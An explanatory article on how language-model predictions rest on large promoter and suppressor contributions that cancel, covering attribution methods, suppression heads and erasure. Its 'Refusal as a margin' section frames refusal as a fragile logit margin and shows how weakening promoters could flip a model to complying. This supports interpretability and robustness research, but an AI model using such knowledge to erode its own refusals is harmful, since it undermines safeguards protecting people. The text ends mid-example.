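# Behaviors that rest on large opposing contributions cancelling each other

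## Sums of opposing contributions inside a language model

Large language models produce text one piece at a time. At each step, the model scores every possible next piece and picks from among the high scorers. Each score is the sum of contributions from thousands of parts of the network, some positive and some negative. Often the positive and negative totals are each much larger than the difference between them. For example, a model that continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" can contain parts that strongly raise the score for "Rome" and parts that lower it by nearly as much, so the answer depends on the small difference.

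This cancellation matters to anyone who wants to know which part of a model causes a behavior. It also matters to anyone who needs a behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests, to survive changes to the model.

### The running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the design as a column of stacked blocks. Text enters at the bottom as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original 2017 transformer). The vector then passes through the blocks, which number from 12 to 96 or more. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward layer (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. The attention layer consists of attention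 heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights, and the feedforward layer consists of neurons.

Each of these parts computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The vector at any point in the stack is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

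The sum divides more finely than whole layers. Standard descriptions join the outputs of the heads end to end and multiply the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that cutting the matrix into one block per head gives the same numbers, so each head in effect adds its own vector. Neurons separate in the same way, each adding a fixed vector scaled by how active the neuron is. The state of the stream at the top of the network is therefore

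r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where e is the embedding and each c is the output of one component. A component can be a layer, a head or a neuron, depending on the level of detail an analysis needs. At a fine level there are many: Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counts 46,080 in a twelve-layer model built on the plan of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

Opposing terms arise easily in a language model because its layers can only add to the residual stream, so removing information means adding its negative. Room in the stream is scarce, and information stays there until something removes it. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information in this way. Opposing terms may also arise when later layers correct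 earlier ones. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) examines a toy model that predicts the next vector in a sequence. Heads in its lowest layer added in the direction of the right answer, while heads two layers up added in the opposite direction. The paper hypothesizes, but does not prove, that the early heads overshoot and the later ones pull the answer back.

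### From the sum to a score

After the last layer, the model rescales r (layer normalization) and multiplies the result by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one raw score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Multiplication by a matrix distributes over addition, so without the rescaling each logit would split at once into one term per component. The rescaling is

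LN(r) = γ ⊙ (r − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of r, γ and β are constants from training, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The only awkward step, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, is the division by σ, since σ depends on every component at once. The usual remedy is to run the model on the text, record the value that σ took, and treat it as a constant. With the embedding counted as c₀, the logit of token t is then

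zₜ = k₀ + k₁ + … + kₙ, with kᵢ = wₜ · (γ ⊙ (cᵢ − μᵢ))/σ

Here wₜ is the unembedding vector of the token, and μᵢ is the mean of the entries of cᵢ. The constant β adds one more term per token, which is the same for every text. Each kᵢ is the contribution of one component, and the contributions sum exactly to the model's logit. Authors differ on which contributions they include. Oskin, for instance, leaves out the embedding, so its total covers only the heads and neurons.

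The equation is guaranteed to be exact only for the run in which σ was recorded. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that researchers rely on it too heavily. If one component's output changes, every later layer receives a different input, so the later terms change too. Those changes cannot be predicted from the sum, so finding out what would happen in an altered run takes an experiment. The note adds that the output of any neural network, even one without a running total, is trivially a sum in this sense.

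### Margin, net and gross

A single logit is an awkward thing to keep accounts on, because its zero point is arbitrary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 1 to every logit leaves the model's output unchanged. What decides between two outcomes a and b is the margin:

m = zₐ − z_b

Under softmax, token a is eᵐ times as probable as token b, where the margin m is a's logit minus b's. The two are equally probable when m is zero. Each component contributes the amount it adds to a's logit minus the amount it adds to b's, and these contributions sum to the margin. A head that raises the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" equally, perhaps because it favors city names in general, contributes nothing to the margin between them.

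Oskin takes b to be the strongest rival of the predicted token and prefers margins because removing components distorts the raw logits. The removal shrinks the residual stream, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and all the logits inflate together. On GPT-2, this distortion gave the raw-logit effect of removing components the wrong sign. But a margin can rise either because the favored answer's logit rose or because the rival's fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the separate logits as well.

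Now suppose that the margin of "Rome" over "Paris" has four contributions: +6, +4, −5 and −4. The components with positive contributions are promoters of the outcome and the ones with negative contributions are suppressors. The promoters total +10 and the suppressors −9. Three quantities describe the sum:

- Net: N = Σ kᵢ = 10 − 9 = 1
- Gross: G = Σ |kᵢ| = 10 + 9 = 19
- Gross-to-net ratio: G/|N| = 19/1 = 19

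If every component contributed in the same direction, gross would equal net and the ratio would be 1. The ratio grows without limit as the two sides approach equality, and it is undefined when they are equal. In the example, the net of 1 makes "Rome" about 2.7 times as probable as "Paris", and the gross is 19. These numbers are invented but plausible. Oskin found opposing contributions at a median of seven times the net across eighteen models, which gives a ratio of about 15.

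The ratio of gross to net depends on how finely the analyst divides the network. Suppose the +6 and the −5 come from two heads in one layer. Counting whole layers then gives +1, +4 and −4, so the gross is 9 and the ratio is 9, although the model and its net are the same. A finer division can raise the gross but never lower it, so ratios at different levels of detail are not comparable.

The labels "promoter" and "suppressor" also apply only to a component's effect on one score for one input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. Some of its attention heads lower the logits of digits already present in a column and raise those of digits still missing. The same head can therefore suppress 3 and promote 7 on one puzzle, then do the reverse on another.

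### Three ways to measure a component's effect

Ablation replaces a component's output with a substitute and runs the rest of the model again. The substitute may be zero, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on another text. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero is not a special value for the network. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, averages a layer's output separately at each position in the text, which preserves the output's general level but removes information specific to the input. If the other components' outputs stay the same, setting the +4 promoter to zero leaves a margin of 6 − 9 = −3, and the model answers "Paris". If that promoter contributes +3 on an average text, substituting the average removes only 1 and leaves a tie. The real result may match neither figure, because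 later components respond to the change. Suppose the −5 suppressor computes its output from what the +4 promoter added, and falls to −1 when the promoter is set to zero. The margin is then 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, the same as before the ablation, and the experimenter may conclude that the promoter did nothing.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produces on a carefully chosen second text. In Heimersheim and Nanda's procedure, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal outputs, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's output with the saved one, and records how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Because both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, the test identifies components that depend on which landmark is named, rather than those that handle the language or the type of question.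 If the +4 promoter contributes −4 on the Louvre prompt, patching it changes the margin from 1 to −7 if the other contributions stay fixed, twice the change that zeroing it would cause. Copying from a prompt that lacks the behavior into one that has it ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary, while the opposite copy ("denoising") tests whether it is enough to restore the behavior. A component with a backup can pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test.

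Direct logit attribution involves no second run. It credits each component with its own kᵢ from the equation above, read off a single pass, and this makes it by far the cheapest of the three. Its accuracy depends on what one wants from it. Baroni and colleagues compared it with the true direct effect of a component, which they obtained by subtracting the component's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalization:

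direct effect = LN(r)·W − LN(r − c)·W

where W is the unembedding matrix. Over 1,000 text sequences in the smallest GPT-2, the two figures for attention heads differed by 49% of the average size of the true effect. In a version of the model that they had retrained to work without layer normalization, the difference was zero, so the frozen σ accounts for all of it. Even the true direct effect ignores everything that happens between a component and the top of the stack. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists the consequences: a later head may amplify a contribution or cancel it, enough in some cases to reverse its sign, and a later feedforward layer may turn an output that looks irrelevant to the answer into one that supports it.

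### Refusal as a margin

The competition between refusing and complying is often visible in the first word of a model's response. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the opening token "I" to stand for refusal in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, because the model's refusals mostly begin with "I cannot" or "I can't". On a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers, which most often began with "The" (31%) or "To" (28%). The margin of "I" over "The" is therefore a rough measure of how far the model leans toward refusing, and it can be split into contributions like any other margin.

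Other researchers set a group of refusing words against a group of complying ones. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) relies on fixed lists, with entries such as "Sure", "Certainly" and "Step 1" on the complying side. The lists are crude, since an entry like "Step 1" brings in the digit 1, which turns up in all sorts of text, although the results held when the experimenters altered the lists. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, define their score as

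log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

with r running over the refusing tokens and c over the complying ones. By the softmax rule this is the logarithm of the total probability of the refusing tokens divided by that of the complying tokens, so it is a margin between two groups. Unlike the difference of two logits, it does not break into one fixed term per component. Weng and colleagues instead compute the score just before and just after each layer adds its output, and credit the layer with the change. Since each change starts from the value where the previous one ended, the changes add up exactly to the total movement from the bottom of the network to the top. These are signed contributions too, though the credit a layer receives now depends on what the stream already held when the layer's turn came.

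In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compute the refusal direction as the difference between a model's average internal state on prompts that call for non-compliance and its average state on benign ones.

### Explanation and stability

In the same example, now treated as the margin of refusing over complying, the promoters contribute +10 and the suppressors −9, for a net of 1. This cancellation can mislead anyone trying to explain the behavior. Each of the four components is several times larger than the result, so each can look like the cause of the refusal or the main obstacle to it. An analyst who kept only the +6 promoter would "recover" six times the original margin. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem, in which an account that omits the suppressors appears to explain all of the behavior or more, and call it unsolved.

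How fragile a refusal is depends both on the ratio of the total contributions to the margin and on whether a change to the model affects the promoters and suppressors together. Suppose the promoters add up to 10 and the suppressors to 9, so the margin is 1 and the ratio is 19. If a change weakens only the promoters by 10%, the margin falls to 0 and the model is equally likely to refuse or comply. If it weakens both sides by 10%, the margin falls only to 0.9 and the model still refuses.

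## How much of a prediction cancels, and which parts push against it

Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published the broadest measurements of cancellation in September 2026, including the median of seven times the net. They cover six models that Oskin trained and twelve public ones, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. Most of the experiments used a baseline model that Oskin trained on GPT-2's design. For every point of net score in that model, the promoters add about 21 points and the suppressors take away about 20, a gross-to-net ratio of about 41.

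### Three ways to count the components behind a prediction

How many components does it take to produce most of a prediction? Oskin answered this for 115 of the baseline's predictions, each one the model's top choice with a probability of at least 30%. A component here is a single neuron or a single attention channel, which is one of the 64 numbers that each head produces. The procedure ranks the 46,080 components by contribution and adds them up from the top until they reach 90% of a total. The answer depends on which total the analyst picks:

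- Reaching 90% of the net takes 53 components.
- Reaching 90% of the promoters' total takes 11,974, about a quarter of the model.
- Reaching 90% of the gross takes 23,971, just over half of the model.

The counts differ because each uses 90% of a different total, while the predictions and contributions stay the same. In the earlier example of "Rome" against "Paris", the contributions are +6, +4, −5 and −4. The net is 1, and the +6 promoter alone exceeds 90% of it. The promoters' total is 10, and reaching 90% of it (9) takes both promoters. The gross is 19, and reaching 90% of it (17.1) takes all four components.

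Oskin argues for the net count because the other two treat the cancelling contributions as part of the explanation. Raising the threshold from 80% to 99% also changes the net count by less than a factor of two. But like an account of the "Rome" example that stops at the +6 promoter, it leaves out the effect of the rest of the sum. The 53 components add up to nine tenths of the net, while the other 46,027 include promoters that total about twenty times the net and suppressors that total about as much. Leaving all of those out is reasonable only if they would offset each other whatever the model was about to predict. The count cannot establish that, so Oskin ran experiments.

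### Removing components, and keeping only a few

The first experiment removed the components that contributed most at the position where the model makes the prediction, starting with one and removing more until the predicted token changed. This took a median of 13 components. Removing the same number at random almost never changed the prediction. That median excludes the 27% of the baseline's predictions that no removal from the top of the ranking changed. In some other cases, removing more components restored a prediction that removing fewer had changed, which could not happen if each removal just subtracted a fixed number.

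A component's contribution can change when other components are removed. Oskin found that removing the top 4 components lowered the token's logit by only 42% of the sum of their contributions. The figure was 50% for the top 16 and 47% for the top 64. The remaining components received different inputs and made up the rest. Direct contributions therefore overstate how much the logit falls after removal by about a factor of two, at least for the strongest promoters in this model.

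The second experiment instead kept only a small set of neurons and attention channels at the position, set all the others to zero, and checked whether the model still produced the same token. The search for this set began with the components whose removal changes the answer, restored whatever those components needed as input until the token came back, and then cut every member that the set could do without. The median set had 8 components. Eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight highest contributors did so only 7% of the time. Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions that the model got right with nothing kept.

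These sets are small partly because the test removes the opposition. In the intact model, the promoters have to outweigh suppressors worth twenty times the net, but when everything else is set to zero, a few components have almost nothing to outweigh. To address this, Oskin replaced the zeros with an estimate of each layer's routine output, and a simpler version of the search then returned 18 components, against 16 with zeros. The small sets are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the zeros, although the estimate may also leave out much of the real opposition. The sets are not unique either. When Oskin started the search from random components, a fifth of the resulting sets had no member in common with the original ones. So a model usually contains several small groups that could each produce the token, and finding one does not show that the intact model relies on it.

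The public models behave in much the same way. All figures below are Oskin's medians:

| Model | Components for 90% of net | Components for 90% of gross | Removals that change the prediction | Smallest set found that reproduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 |
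| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |

OPT's count by gross is about 100 times its count by net, while for the other public models the factor runs from 264 to 1,102. OPT is the only one of the twelve whose neurons use ReLU, a function that outputs exactly zero for any negative input. Oskin also trained a copy of the baseline with ReLU, and the factor fell from 452 to 98. A likely reason is that a ReLU neuron with a negative input contributes nothing to either side, whereas the smoother functions in most current models leave a small output that has to be cancelled. The amount of cancellation therefore depends partly on the choice of activation function, which is unrelated to any particular behavior.

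### Is the opposing mass housekeeping?

Oskin interprets most of the cancelling contributions as coming from components that maintain the residual stream by moving information between layers and keeping many kinds of content separate in a limited space. This maintenance should not consistently favor or oppose the next token, so it would add thousands of small positive and negative contributions to that token's logit that sum to nearly zero.

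The case rests largely on ruling out other explanations. One is that the extra components prepare information for later tokens. To test this, Oskin kept only the components behind the current prediction, deleted the rest at that position, and compared the damage with that from keeping a random set of the same size. For the current token, keeping the components behind the prediction did a quarter as much damage as keeping the random set. For later tokens, up to 512 ahead, the two did equal damage, so the deleted components were not mainly storing information for those tokens. Another explanation is that the extra components promote rival tokens. The models do promote rivals, and in six of them the runner-up's net score was 63% to 84% of the winner's. But a few dozen components account for each rival, while the cancellation involves tens of thousands.

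Oskin then fitted one fixed linear map per layer, used for every text, to predict what the layer will add from the state it receives. In the baseline, the map captured 74% of the update by vector length, or about 55% by squared length, the usual basis for statements about explained variance. So roughly half of what a layer writes is routine, in the sense that a fixed linear map can predict it. Replacing a single layer's real output with the map's prediction left the model's answer unchanged in 92% of cases. The housekeeping reading is right only if the routine part is also the part that cancels at the output, and these results don't show that.

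Oskin split each component's activity into its average over all positions and its deviation from that average. In the baseline, the constant part carried about three quarters of the mass on both sides of the sum. Components make these contributions in every context, so they can hardly be a response to the token in question. The constant share was only half in GPT-2 and a quarter in the more recent Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, where most of the opposing mass does vary with the text. Constant offsets can also badly distort the net count. In one of Oskin's training runs, four attention channels with large constant outputs dominated the sum, so that one or two components seemed to explain a whole prediction, but the count was 94 once the constants were removed.

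### The search for circuits that mean "not this token"

If suppressors have a specific function, their effect should be visible where the model nearly predicts a token but predicts another instead. Oskin collected a hundred pairs of passages for each of six models. The two passages in a pair end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, X in one and Y in the other. Oskin then tested whether any part of the model pushes X down in the passage where it predicts Y.

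Every token receives a great deal of negative contribution, so the comparison needs controls. Oskin compared the losing token with another of the model's fifty most likely tokens and with a random token from the vocabulary. In GPT-2, the negative contributions added up to 86% of the positive ones for the losing token, 88% for the likely competitor and 101% for the random token. As a third control, Oskin kept the sizes of the losing token's contributions and shuffled their signs. In the real data, 24% of GPT-2's components made up 90% of the negative total, compared with 23% after shuffling, so the negative contributions were no more concentrated than chance would produce.

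Removing components led to the same conclusion. In GPT-2, removing the eight strongest suppressors of the losing token raised its logit by 1.6, but the same removal raised the winning token's logit by 1.8. Across the six models, removing eight of the winner's promoters changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs. Removing eight of the loser's suppressors made the loser the predicted token in only 8% to 26%, and Oskin reports that this would work as well for any token. In nearly all pairs, the losing token kept a positive net score and lost because the winner's promoters added more, typically by three to five logits.

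This is decent evidence about ordinary text but much weaker evidence about refusals, since none of the measured predictions is a refusal. In Oskin's pairs, the losing token is a worse continuation of the passage. When a model refuses a request, the complying answer may be an excellent continuation that developers have trained the model not to give, and that training could create suppressors that ordinary passages never activate. The study is also one author's work and credits components only for their direct contributions, so it would miss a component that suppresses a token by changing what later components do.

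### Suppressors with a known job

Earlier work on small models did find components that lower particular tokens for identifiable reasons. The best-known case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who worked out how GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version, completes sentences in which one of two names comes up twice. In one example, Mary and John go to a store together, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the margin of the right name over the repeated one averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The researchers traced most of this to 26 attention heads, which divide the work as follows:

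- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads act at the second "John" and register that the name has occurred before. Previous-token heads supply the induction heads with what they need.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry that information to the end of the sentence. There they reduce the attention that the next group pays to "John".
- Name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit. Backup name movers do the same if the regular ones are missing.
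- Negative name movers also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

To find the heads that act directly on the output, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through other heads. Replacing the name movers cut the margin, while replacing the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero), increased it. On a test of whether a head writes the opposite of the name it reads, these two scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. They consistently work against the right answer, on a task the model almost never gets wrong. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads let the model hedge, since confident mistakes incur a high loss in training.

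McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function. Language models learn to repeat words, because a word that has appeared once in a passage is more likely to appear again. This sometimes produces wrong predictions. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", which is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" because it matches that prediction, then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

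The model's weights support this. One half of an attention head determines which earlier tokens it attends to, and the other determines what it writes after attending to them. McDougall and colleagues tested both halves of head 10.7 on every token in the vocabulary. When the incoming state predicted a token, the head attended most strongly to that token in 95.7% of cases. When the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten it lowered most in 84.7% of cases. The first test used idealized inputs, so it describes the real head only approximately. In a check on real text, the researchers deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of the head's effect remained, as measured by the change in the model's output probabilities.

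In the naming task, the name movers copy "Mary" from the text, and head 10.7 lowers it, as it usually does with copied words. On average, this lowers the model's prediction error and reduces overconfidence, which most other heads increase. McDougall and colleagues do not know why training produces such heads. Possible reasons include better calibration and the correction of crude copying.

Head 10.7 is an example of coupled suppression, because it computes its output from the prediction it opposes. If the copying heads predict "Mary" less strongly, head 10.7 attends to that prediction less and suppresses it less, which matters when damage weakens the heads that promote it. Suppression can also be independent. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a toy model that sorts lists of numbers, in which one head copies tokens and another suppresses them. Both heads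 read the input in parallel, so the suppressing head's output does not depend on what the copying head writes. Ablation suggested that the suppressing head plays a minor supporting role, slightly adjusting the copying head's output.

### Copying first, suppression later

Copy suppression also occurs in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia, a family of open models with many published training checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used those checkpoints in *Copying Before Suppression* to study how the two sides of the naming task develop. Early in training, the Pythia models temporarily favored the wrong name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model picked the right name only 32% of the time, although its general text prediction improved throughout.

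At that point, a set of heads was already copying the repeated name to the output. Replacing those heads' output with an average improved the margin in every model tested. The suppressor was not yet working. In the finished 160M model, one head puts 93% of its attention from the end of the sentence on the second "John" and strongly lowers that name's logit. At step 2,000, the same head put less than 1% of its attention there and barely affected the logit. When Dahiya and Blondin moved the head's finished weights into the early model, the model's margin rose from −0.75 to +0.85.

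In this case the suppressor lowers the wrong name, which increases the margin of "Mary" over "John", whereas GPT-2's negative name movers lower the right name and reduce that margin. Replacing the Pythia head's output in the fully trained models reduced the margin by 2.66 logits at 160M, 1.76 at 410M and 1.59 at 1B. The reduction at 160M was 70% of the original 3.79-logit margin, but with the head's output replaced, that model still scored the right name above the wrong one in 78% of sentences.

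The order of events fits the idea that suppression forms to correct copying, since suppressing copies wouldn't help a model that doesn't yet make any. Dahiya and Blondin raise this possibility but don't test it. The order might also come from the training data.

### Suppression neurons near the output

Individual neurons can be suppressors too. Researchers can see which logits a neuron moves by comparing the vector it adds with every token's unembedding vector. A neuron that strongly raises the logits of a small group of tokens is called a prediction neuron, and one that strongly lowers the logits of such a group is called a suppression neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that in all five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Medium it studied, prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the network, until a sudden shift to suppression neurons at the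 very end. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found more suppression neurons than prediction neurons in the last few layers of several model families. It suggests that they may delete leftover information, lower tokens that would not fit or reduce excess confidence. In some Pythia models, predictions do become less certain in the final layers. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also found both kinds of neuron mainly in the last layers of OLMo-7B.

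These labels come from the weights, which show what a neuron does when its activity is positive. In many recent models, including Llama and Qwen, gated feedforward layers let activity be positive or negative. Oskin found that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction in Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B had negative activity during that prediction, which reverses their effect. In models like these, a "suppression neuron" can promote the tokens it is labelled as suppressing. The number of suppression neurons is therefore a poor measure of how much suppression takes place on a given text.

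### Do the known suppressors contradict Oskin?

The results can be compared directly in GPT-2 small, which contains head 10.7 and is one of the six models in which Oskin looked for suppressors of the losing token. Oskin found no suppression beyond what any token receives. Both results can be right, because Oskin's search would miss much of what the earlier studies found.

The S-inhibition heads are the part of GPT-2 small that most resembles a "not John" circuit. They keep "John" from winning by turning the name movers' attention away from it. They don't write against "John" at the output, so a measure of direct contributions misses this effect. The negative name movers do write to the output, but they lower the winning name, "Mary". Removing them makes the model more confident in "Mary", whereas Oskin was looking for components whose removal lets a losing token win.

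The search could have caught copy suppression in cases like "love and war", where the head does suppress a losing token. But this happens only when the token is already in the text and earlier components are predicting it strongly. McDougall and colleagues found that 5% of text positions account for half of head 10.7's benefit to the model. Oskin reports medians over a hundred ordinary pairs, and a median can easily miss an effect that is strong in only a few of them. Oskin also treats each head as 64 separate channels, so removing the eight strongest suppressors removes at most an eighth of head 10.7. When the competitor used as the control is itself a likely word from the text, the head lowers that word too, which shrinks the difference between the two.

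The Pythia heads are harder to reconcile with Oskin's account. Replacing a single one removed half or more of the margin in two of the three models, and in the smallest it made the wrong name score higher than the right one in about a fifth of sentences. Oskin excluded the Pythia family because its layers are arranged differently, so no model appears in both studies. But Dahiya and Blondin also found suppressing heads in two other GPT-2 models, where replacing them reduced the margin by 1.9 and 1.5 logits. GPT-2-style models evidently have suppressing heads that matter to the outcome, on prompts that require suppression.

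It is not yet known how much of the total opposition comes from these heads. On an ordinary prediction, most of it may well come from routine processing unrelated to any particular answer, while on some prompts a few heads with a specific function decide the outcome. Running Oskin's accounting on the naming task, with whole heads as components, would show how much of the opposition there comes from heads like 10.7. Until someone does this, a high gross-to-net ratio is not evidence that a model is suppressing a particular answer.

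### Excitation and inhibition in vision models

The same problem is easier to see in image classifiers. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) asked what keeps a feature from responding to the wrong image, such as a banana detector to a duck's bill. Inhibition is useful on images that would otherwise activate the feature. These are not necessarily the images that drive the feature's input furthest below zero. Their network, InceptionV1, uses ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, so training has no reason to make the input as negative as possible.

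Hamblin and colleagues looked for images that strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, which they call maximally tense images. For each image, they computed how much every unit in the preceding layer contributed to the feature by multiplying the unit's activity by the feature's sensitivity to it. They added up the positive and negative contributions separately. One feature they tested detects curves in a particular orientation. Some of its tense images had a matching curve in one place and a curve of the opposite orientation in another, so the excitation and inhibition came from different parts of the image. In others, both came from the same spot, where some channels excited the feature and others inhibited it. Without the inhibition, the feature would respond to all of these images by mistake.

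The pattern can also arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An unrelated feature then causes some accidental excitation, which the network needs inhibition to cancel. Hamblin and colleagues point out that this can produce large positive and negative totals on an image that contains nothing relevant to the feature. This explanation is close to Oskin's idea of housekeeping, and it means that even a striking balance of opposing contributions may be irrelevant to the behavior under study.

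The relationship between supporting and opposing contributions can also change with depth. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured contributions to the top score in ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images. Its method, CODEC, begins with a form of attribution in which a layer's contributions add up to the score. Each channel in this network covers the whole image, so it can support the answer in one region and oppose it in another. Melander and colleagues totalled each channel's supporting and opposing contributions separately. In early layers, channels that contributed strongly for the answer also contributed strongly against it. This link weakened steadily with depth, and channels came to act mostly in one direction.

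The researchers suggest that early channels need both signs to remove redundancy between neighboring parts of an image, much as cells in the retina do. CODEC then groups channels that tend to contribute together. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels that mattered most in two such groups greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. It is easier to alter only one side of an answer when separate channels push for and against it than when the same channels do both. It is unknown whether language models sort their promoters and suppressors by depth in the same way. Their suppression neurons are concentrated in the last layers, which suggests some sorting, but ResNet-50 also relies on comparisons across space that have no direct counterpart in text.

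## How cancelling parts mislead attribution by direct contribution

The credits that direct logit attribution assigns to components sum exactly to the model's score, but they can still mislead an analyst about how the model works. Some components get credit for output that later components delete. Others have real effects but get zero credit because they act through two routes that offset each other.

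### Credit for output that later components erase

Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove old information from the residual stream by writing its negative. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of this in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer trained on web text and Python code. In this process, which they call erasure, one component writes a vector to the stream and later components read it. Then another component reads it and writes the opposite vector.

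To track how much of a component's output remains in the stream at each layer, they defined the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is the component's output and a is the state of the stream. A ratio of 1 means all of b remains in the stream, and 0 means none of it does. If b is (2, 0) and the stream is (2, 5), the ratio is 4/4 = 1. If a later component adds (−1.8, 0), the stream becomes (0.2, 5) and the ratio falls to 0.1. The same formula can identify erasers. If a is instead another component's output, a negative ratio means that component writes against b.

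Over 300 samples of training text, head 2 in layer 0 (counting from zero) stood out. Its ratio was about 1 from when it wrote its output through layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in opposition to its output. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of it, but they removed less than 70% in a quarter of cases and more than 112% in another quarter.

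The ratio alone can't show that these heads respond to head 2, since they might write in the opposite direction for some other reason. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 2's output from the values that the six heads copy and left the rest of their input unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, meaning most of the erasure had stopped, so erasure is a form of coupled suppression.

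Suppose head 2 adds 2 to the margin of "bottom" over "top", and the erasing heads subtract 1.8. Direct logit attribution gives +2 and −1.8, which correctly sum to 0.2. But these values make it look as if head 2 strongly promotes "bottom" and the erasing heads oppose it, when they are only removing head 2's output from the residual stream. Zeroing head 2 would lower the margin by just 0.2, because the erasing heads would have nothing to erase. The two contributions also add 3.8 to the gross total (the sum of absolute values) but only 0.2 to the net.

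In GELU-4L, the direct contributions of head 2 and the erasing heads do tend to oppose each other. The researchers took 30 text samples and, at every position, split the margin between the model's top two predictions into direct contributions. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depends on head 2. The correlation between the two contributions was −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled 61% of head 2's apparent contribution. This figure can be lower than the 90.7% because a margin depends on only one direction in the stream.

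They then wrote prompts to mislead the method. They chose four tokens, including "bottom" and "Church", whose unembedding vectors line up with head 2's output, and wrote a prompt for each that makes it the model's top prediction. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07, and head 2 gets substantial credit. When they gave head 2 unrelated text instead, using 300 different passages, its credit for "bottom" hardly changed. The same replacement sharply changed the credit of the other heads that had scored highest on these prompts.

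So the cupboard is not why head 2 favors "bottom". This test alone does not show that head 2's credit is false, because a head that always favored "bottom", and whose output survived to the end, would give the same result and really raise the logit. Showing that the credit is false also requires the erasure result.

An output that barely depends on the text resembles the constant contributions that Oskin measured. Erasing such constants may explain part of the cancellation in larger models, but the evidence here for this erasure comes from one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues advise analysts to test prompts with different right answers, so that a constant contribution helps on some prompts and hurts on others, and to check the results with activation patching.

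### A cause whose total effect is zero

The opposite mistake is to overlook a cause because its effects offset each other. The philosopher Germund Hesslow gave the standard example in 1976. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots) directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. If the two effects are equally strong, women who take the pill get thrombosis as often as women who don't.

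Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, express the example in two linear equations, shown here without random noise:

Z = αX

Y = βZ − γX

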